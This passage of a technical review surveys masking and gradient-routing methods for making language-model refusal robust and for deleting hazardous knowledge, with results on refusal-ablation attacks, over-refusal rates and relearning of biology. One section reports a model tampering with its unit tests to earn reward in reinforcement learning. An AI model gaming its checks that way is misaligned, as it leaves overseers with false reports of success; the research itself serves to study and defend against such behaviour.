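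The ranking among those six is less certain. Each attack score is an average over 313 requests, so its standard error is at most 0.03, and the gap between 0.23 and 0.38 is unlikely to come from the choice of requests. But every schedule has only one score, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Training with the gradual schedule for twice as long made the score worse, at 0.32, which suggests that this variation could be large. If chance can move a score by that much, the difference between 0.23 and 0.31 may not be real.

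The schedules also differ in how much they silence. Over 1,000 steps, gradual silencing keeps a safety neuron off 60% of the time on average, while silencing everything from the start keeps it off throughout. Silencing a changing random 60% matches the gradual schedule's average and scored 0.31, so the order of silencing can explain a difference of at most 0.08. Silencing everything at once might also catch up with more training, since it was avoided because recovery was slow.

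Training for one pass through the data instead of two reduced the benefit, giving a score of 0.45. If Gemma trained only on the 1,000 safety examples, one pass took 500 steps, and the last two fifths of the safety neurons would never have been suppressed.

Only one schedule restores all the safety neurons before training ends, which lets the model adjust to their return. It silences them all at first, then gradually brings them back. It scored 0.31, better than the 0.38 for keeping them all silent throughout but worse than ABS-Align's 0.23. In the two-weight example, training after the mask is lifted weakens the backup. These scores do not show whether that happened here, and DPO may weaken the backup less because it has no fixed target.

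Tests on one small model are enough to establish that a schedule can work and that choosing the right neurons can make a large difference, but not that gradual silencing is best in general. A larger model may have more backup units and lose fewer abilities when all its safety neurons are silenced, which would remove much of the reason to silence them gradually.

### Can the old and new mechanisms refuse too much together?

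Overshoot does little harm on dangerous requests, because a model can't refuse them more than 100% of the time. It matters for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Suppose a model's chance of refusing is

sigmoid(old + new − 2)

where "old" and "new" are the contributions of the original safety neurons and of their replacements. The old contribution is 4 for a harmful request and 1 for a question about killing a computer process. Before training, the new contribution is 0, so the model refuses the first request 88% of the time and the second 27%.

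If the old neurons are masked while the new ones are trained to make the same contributions, lifting the mask adds the two sets of contributions together. The chance of refusal then rises from 88% to 99.8% for the harmful request and from 27% to 50% for the harmless one.

Training can prevent this. If it also includes the harmless question and teaches the new neurons to contribute 0 there, the chance of refusing that question stays at 27% after the mask is lifted. ABS-Align's harmless examples can have this effect, even though the safety neurons are silent when the model trains on them.

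Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured over-refusal with 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions containing alarming words such as "kill". The refusal rate went from 2% to 4% on Gemma, from 5% to 1% on Llama-3-8B and from 3% to 1% on Qwen, and stayed at 4% on Llama-3.2-3B. With 100 prompts, a rate of 4% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these results rule out a large overshoot on such prompts but not a small one.

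On Gemma, over-refusal was higher in the two control runs, at 6% and 7%. These figures come from the table, which contradicts the text's description of the rate as slightly lower. The differences are again within chance, and there is no evidence here that restoring the safety neurons caused extra refusals.

The test may also be too easy. Another 150 prompts from the same collection were among the harmless training examples, and a response counts as a refusal only if it contains certain phrases. ABS-Align trains models against stock refusals on harmless requests, so a model could learn to avoid the usual phrases without helping.

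### Deep Refusal

Llama-3-8B refused 1% of the same 100 prompts after training with ABS-Align and 48% after training with another method, Deep Refusal. ABS-Align also had a lower score than Deep Refusal in all four kinds of attack on this model, so its low over-refusal did not come with weaker protection.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced Deep Refusal. It suppresses a direction instead of neurons. The activity at one point in a network is a list of numbers, h, and a direction is a list of the same length, r, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Removing the direction gives

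new h = h − (r · h) × r

For example, if h is (2, 1) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then r · h is 2 and the new h is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. This is a forward mask with a gate of 0 on one direction, and it can affect many neurons at once.

During training, Deep Refusal removes the refusal direction at random. It selects each layer with probability p, then each word position in a selected layer with probability p, so the direction is missing at a fraction p² of all positions. After training, the direction is always present. Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B, with these results.

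| p | Share of positions suppressed | Success of removing the direction later | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 49.5% |

Over-refusal rises steadily with suppression, as expected from overshoot. The increase from 20% to 49.5% is over six times its standard error. Setting p = 0.5 already blocks nearly all the attacks, so the highest settings add little benefit.

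Over-refusal may have another explanation. The method also removes the direction on harmless requests, which may make them harder for the model to tell apart from harmful ones, so it may learn to refuse both. Measuring over-refusal with the direction still removed would help distinguish the two explanations, because overshoot should appear only once the direction returns.

Results on other models do not suggest that the overshoot is general. The next table compares Deep Refusal at its usual p = 0.5 with the same training without suppression.

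| Over-refusal | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suppression | 20% | 43% | 36% | 28.5% |
| Deep Refusal | 29% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 30.5% |

Suppression more than halved over-refusal on Mistral and halved it on Llama-2, so whatever raised it on Llama-3 is not strong enough to raise it on every model.

The 29% here and the 48% that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured are not directly comparable, because Xie and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of them from a second collection, and had a language model judge whether each response was a refusal. Both methods' training data included harmless prompts that sound harmful, so including such prompts does not by itself explain the gap between Deep Refusal and ABS-Align. One difference is that ABS-Align explicitly trains the model to reject refusals to harmless requests, while Deep Refusal only trains it to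 imitate good answers.

Deep Refusal also lowered Llama-3-8B's maths accuracy from 75.4% to 72.4% and its score on a conversation test from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Even without suppression, the same training lowered the conversation score to 6.28.

Updating the direction during training made the method much worse. Removing the direction from the trained model succeeded on 75.8% of harmful requests, compared with 0.2% when the direction stayed fixed during training. Xie and colleagues found that the updated direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. Re-selecting neurons did help NeuronGuard, so whether updates help probably depends on how reliably a method can find its target as the network changes.

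### How unmasked passes and KL terms limit overshoot

An unmasked pass trains the network in the form people will use. If the old and new mechanisms together cause too many refusals, the loss on that pass rises, and training can correct the problem before the mask is permanently removed.

Deep Refusal almost never runs a training pass with every layer unmasked. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so at p = 0.5 the chance that a pass selects none of them for masking is less than one in four billion. Each position still keeps its refusal direction 75% of the time, so the network does train with the direction present, but not in every layer at once.

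ABS-Align has no fully unmasked passes either. DPO discourages large changes by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original, but some of the model's neurons are silent during that comparison. The comparison therefore limits how far the masked network drifts, but doesn't directly limit the restored one.

Mask2Shield runs harmless requests with all neurons on, and its KL term penalises any departure from the original model's answers. In the two-mechanism example, this would push the chance of refusing the harmless question back towards 27%. Without this term, Ying and colleagues saw refusals spread to maths answers. That result does not show that overshoot was the cause, because the KL term is the only part of the loss that uses harmless requests, and a model trained only to refuse may refuse too much even without a mask.

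In NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues use a KL term to keep the model's outputs on harmful requests similar with and without the mask, so lifting the mask should change little on those requests. The term does not apply to harmless requests, where overshoot would cause damage.

### Suppressing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning

Researchers also suppress directions to stop a model from learning something. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, removes the directions for an unwanted concept while the model learns a new task, but not when the model is later used. By the chain rule, removing a direction from the activity also removes it from the gradient that flows back to earlier layers, so those layers get no training signal to produce activity along it.

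Overshoot is less of a concern here, because nothing is meant to replace the suppressed concept. The danger is redistribution. If the concept helps with the training task, the model may learn to represent it in other directions, just as it learns to produce refusals with other neurons.

Preventative steering reverses the procedure by adding a direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The added direction already supplies the trait, so fine-tuning pushes the weights less towards learning it. In the two-weight network, if an outside contribution supplied 0.5, a and b would learn only the other half of the target. Removing the contribution would then leave the output at 0.5, below the target, whereas lifting the mask makes the output overshoot.

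Removing such a direction can change a model's refusals even if the direction represents something other than refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (made-up facts). The table compares models trained without steering to models trained with the strongest steering, after the added direction was removed.

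| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Strength of hallucination after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering changed refusals much more than hallucination, its target. This may be partly because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly weakened refusal, and steering prevented some of that damage. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the change in refusals. Tang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so the models may also have started refusing those.

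The effects were smaller and inconsistent with a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

A training penalty can also discourage a model from using certain internal features without removing them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss when fine-tuning moves selected features in directions associated with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, flawed data makes a model misbehave much more widely. Penalising larger sets of features usually reduced the misbehaviour further, but the model also learned less from the fine-tuning data. Like a gradient mask, the penalty can be lifted without immediately changing the model's output, but later training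 can then move those features again.

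## Can an ability return after its units are removed for good?

Removing a mask can't restore a unit whose weights have been deleted. If the ability survives or comes back later, the rest of the network must be producing it, which can happen in three ways.

| Explanation | What the network still contains | When the ability shows |
|---|---|---|
| Backup units | Other units that already do the job | At once, without training |
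| Suppression | The knowledge itself, and something that blocks its use | When the block goes, even through training on unrelated data |
| Relearning | Little that is specific to the ability | After training on data that teach it |

The two-weight network can show all three cases. Suppose its output cannot exceed 1, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 1. Deleting *a* changes nothing, because *b* is a backup. If *b* is 0 instead, deleting *a* leaves an output of 0, and training has to relearn the function in *b* from examples. Now suppose someone keeps *a*, with *b* still at 0, and adds a third weight of −0.9. The output is 0, but *a* is intact, and removing the third weight restores the output to 0.9.

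A network that has lost an ability looks the same as one that is only suppressing it until training resumes. Researchers therefore retrain the network and measure how fast the ability returns. The best baseline is a network that never saw the relevant data, since it has to learn the ability from scratch.

### How separable are abilities?

Selective pruning deletes units that are useful for one ability and little else. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to make language models worse at predicting computer code while keeping them good at general text. They scored each neuron by

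score = average size of its output on code / (average size on general text + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text scores 3. One that averages 0.6 on both scores 1, so it stays in the network longer. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, scored the rest again and repeated this.

In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of the language model OPT, removing units could reduce accuracy on code by 80% while reducing accuracy on general text by 20%. Stopping when general accuracy had dropped by 5% reduced accuracy on code by only about 35%. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled. The two abilities are therefore partly separable, but removing most of the coding ability also substantially harms performance on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming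 languages than code was from general text, as one would expect of abilities that have more in common.

Repeated scoring was meant to find backup neurons that take over after a deletion. It worked only slightly better than deleting the same share of neurons all at once. Either few backups appeared, or scoring neurons individually missed them.

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning erases a behaviour more thoroughly than other methods, which may only hide it. They did not test this because retraining large models was too costly.

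### How quickly do removed concepts return?

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran such a test on smaller models trained to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each one responds to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained what was left on the task's full training data. The table shows the F1 score for all types of name, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for models with the same number of neurons removed at random.

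| | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability to recognize place names after pruning, then regained almost all of it after two passes of retraining. Its score of 0.034 after pruning rules out backup units that could already recognize place names on their own. DistilGPT2 is a weaker test because removing its place-name neurons hurt it less than removing random ones, so the ranking used to choose those neurons evidently missed much of what the model relied on.

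The concept also moved. DistilBERT has six layers, and the last one originally held 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names, after a correction for layer size. After retraining it held 9%, while the fourth layer's share had risen from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2 the concept ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. (For DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues report two very different starting distributions, so its layer figures are hard to use.)

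The neurons that took over tended to be ones that had already responded to something related. One responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before retraining, and also to "Maltese" and "Damascus" afterward. Lo and colleagues warn that this link is loose. If it is real, the surviving network already had something useful to build on, and the recovery would fall somewhere between relearning the ability and completing a partial backup.

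However, ordinary relearning is enough to explain the speed. The retraining data label every place name, and the models originally needed only three passes to learn the task. To show that pruning left hidden knowledge behind, one would have to compare these models with equally pruned ones that had never learned the task.

### Gathering an ability in chosen units

Selective pruning has to locate an ability after ordinary training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead chose the location in advance. They masked the gradients of all but a few units, so that only those few would learn the unwanted ability. Gradient masks usually preserve what important units have already learned, as in DAS and SPG.

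The mask depends on the training example. By the chain rule, the gradient at a unit v is a sum over the later units u that use its output, and gradient routing gives every term a weight α:

routed gradient at v = sum over u of α × (routed gradient at u) × (change in u per change in v)

With every α at 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks that route for that example.

The main test used a small language model and a collection of children's stories. The aim was to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the collection.

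1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected words in forest stories, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn.
3. Delete the new neurons.
4. Train very briefly on the other stories, to repair damage from the deletion.
5. As a measurement, retrain on 64 forest stories and record the lowest loss the model reaches on unseen ones.

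In the two-weight network, let *a* be an original weight and *b* a new one, both starting at 0, with a target of 1 on forest stories. Ordinary training raises each to 0.5, so deleting *b* removes half the ability. If the mask blocks *a*, *b* rises to 1 and deleting it removes all of the ability.

The method can also work when some labels are missing. Suppose half of the forest stories have no label and train both weights normally. Then *b* ends at 0.67 and *a* at 0.33, because *b* learns from every story and leaves less error for *a* to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It makes use of gradient starvation, in which the unit that learns first keeps the others from learning. Data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains on the rest, would bring *a* to 1.

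The experiment's results were consistent with this. When some forest stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the ability than data filtering did, both before and after the retraining on 64 stories. But it also led to a higher loss on the other stories, and this loss grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more text.

With perfect labels, filtering resisted retraining best. RMU, a common unlearning method, fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text. It produced the highest loss at first, but retraining on the 64 stories undid most of the increase. After Cloud and colleagues accounted for gradient routing's poorer general performance, it resisted retraining no better than RMU. Combining gradient routing with RMU worked better than either alone.

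They also tried a model of 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After a short repair on general text and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.03 above the original on general text and 0.18 above it on virology text, where perplexity was 20% higher. Some of the effect on virology text therefore lasted, but about nine tenths of the initial increase had gone. These figures come without a filtered model for comparison.

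### Selective gradient masking and its relatives

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and gave it a stronger relearning test. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology in one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. Their version, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

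- On text labelled as biology, the mask blocks the gradients of all weights outside the reserved units.
- On text that is confidently about something else, a forward mask silences the reserved units, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On everything else, training is normal.

This pairing of a hard gradient mask with a forward mask resembles HAT, but its purpose is to make the protected part removable. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero and measured how much further training on biology text the model needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model.

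| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The ordinary model had read roughly 137 million biology tokens in training, going by the shares that Shilov and colleagues report. The masked model needed two thirds of that to relearn the subject, and the RMU model needed a tenth. These amounts are close to what we should see if the masked model had to learn biology again and the RMU model had only suppressed it. Part of the masked model's slowness may be general weakness, since its loss on other subjects was slightly higher, equivalent to about 5% less training. Its advantage over an equally weak filtered model disappeared in the later stages of relearning, leaving it about level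 with the milder filter.

Absorption was strong in a smaller test where the unwanted ability was Spanish. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data, the model did as well in Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model trained on just under 1 million Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a removable module for each sensitive subject, including virology and cybersecurity. After a module was removed, the model was about as hard to retrain on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and much harder to retrain than one that had undergone unlearning. The retraining sample was small, about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery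 with more data, even in models trained on filtered data.

One of their results shows why no deletion can take an ability to zero. A model that had never read stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, because most of what it takes to predict such stories can be learned from other stories. After deletion with the module method, the model predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training.

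*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. A model with 8 billion parameters could earn its reward by solving arithmetic puzzles in code or by tampering with the test that checked the solution. When a monitor flagged an attempt as tampering, only a set of added neurons, meant to be deleted later, learned from it. With those neurons in place, the trained model replaced the test with a trivial one in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting them brought tampering of every kind close to zero, including kinds the monitor could not detect. After the same training without routing, the same deletion left a rate of about 22%, so the routing contributed to the drop.

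Adam would have cancelled constant factors in the mask used by Ward and colleagues. To preserve the factors' effect, they used the unmasked gradients to compute Adam's estimate of the typical size of each weight's gradient.

### Suppressed or erased?

All these methods except the last train a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within already trained mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, copies the eight experts per layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies. General text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off, so the hazardous knowledge in the originals should fade. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the hazardous knowledge that remains.

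The results show the difference between deletion and suppression unusually clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used general instructions, with the life-science material left out.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
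| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU only, after fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

On Qwen and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to where deletion alone had left it. The training data contained little biology, so relearning probably doesn't explain the recovery. RMU had suppressed knowledge that was still in the network, and unrelated training undid the suppression but did not restore what deletion had removed. Gemma recovered less, as did all three models on the matching cybersecurity test.

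However, deletion caused less of the initial drop than RMU did. On Qwen, deletion lowered the score by 20 points and RMU lowered it by another 31. Much of the biology knowledge had remained in the original experts and in the parts of the model that REX does not retrain. A gradient mask alone does little to remove knowledge the model already has. With only the gradient mask, Intern-S2 still scored 68.4% after the deletion, compared with 64.3% for the full method.

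Jin and colleagues emphasise a lower figure for Qwen, 42.8% after fine-tuning. They put the copies back before fine-tuning the whole model, so that the copies absorbed much of what would otherwise have returned, and then deleted them again. Only the developer can do this. 63.0% is probably a better guide to what happens when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model without the copies. Because the fine-tuning data excluded biology, none of these figures measures how quickly the models would relearn it from biology texts.

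In one study of model editing, the edits worked almost entirely by suppressing the old facts. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change a few weight matrices to replace a fact, for example making a model name krypton instead of radium as Marie Curie's discovery. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old fact was still there. They trained a single mask of zeros and ones on 3,000 edits to find which of the edited weights kept the edits in place, then applied it to 1,700 edits of other facts.

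Before masking, three edited models preferred the original fact at most 7% of the time. After a mask set 5% to 15% of the weights in one edited layer to zero, they preferred it for 68% to 82% of the test facts, depending on the model and the editing method. The mask can't have supplied these answers, because it only switches weights off and was not trained on the test facts. The test facts involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so a general push towards common answers might explain some of the effect, but it is unlikely to explain why the masked model's top answer matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

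Holmov and colleagues traced the suppression to attention. An edit makes the changed layer send an exaggerated signal, and later attention layers pick it up so strongly that the original fact no longer reaches the output. The layers in between go on processing much as before. When the mask was already active during editing, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98% to 38%. The result shows that a model can stop giving an answer without having lost it, but not that knowledge survives pruning, since no units were deleted.

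### What makes an ability robust makes it hard to remove

A hazardous ability could survive pruning if it were spread over many units, as Mask2Shield and ABS-Align aim to do with refusal. Gradient routing prevents this spread, which makes the ability easy to delete but would also make it just as easy to lose by accident. A developer would therefore want masks that silence the main refusal units during training, so that refusal spreads to other units, and masks that confine the learning of hazardous knowledge, so that it can be deleted.

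Dropout should be a simple test of this. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make models more redundant and so harder to prune selectively. The table gives the largest gap they reached between the falls in accuracy on code and on general text, in percentage points.

| | OPT | Galactica | RoBERTa | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neurons between the attention layers | 59.6 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
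| Neurons in the attention layers | 28.4 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 46.6 |

In the neurons between the attention layers, the models with dropout were easier to separate, possibly because a network trained with dropout represents fewer features, so each neuron has fewer unrelated functions. Copies of an ability don't prevent separation if pruning finds all of them and they do nothing else. But these models also differ in their training data and design, and only one of them lacks dropout, so the comparison can't show whether dropout caused the difference.

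Units shared between abilities may be a bigger obstacle than multiple copies. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, along with many stories that appeared once. Pruning away the memorised stories damaged the models' general language more than pruning away memorised strings of random tokens, apparently because the models had stored the stories in the same units they used for language in general. REX had a similar problem. Intern-S2 answered 68.2% of ordinary biology and health questions correctly after its copies were deleted and RMU was applied, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone.

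Ghosal and colleagues also found that gradient masks can fail to separate functions. They let repeated stories update one group of neurons and all other stories update the rest. Even before any deletion, general performance was worse than with ordinary training, because most neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the first group made it even worse, because its neurons had been active in every forward pass and the others had come to depend on them. Selective gradient masking and REX use forward masks to address this dependence.

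Ghosal and colleagues propose an alternative that uses forward masks throughout. Each repeated text gets its own set of neurons, active only on that text, while shared neurons learn from all texts. After the text-specific neurons were deleted, general performance matched that of ordinarily trained models, in tests of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The deletion closed more than half of the gap in loss between memorised and unseen texts, so a substantial part of the memorisation may still have been in the shared neurons.
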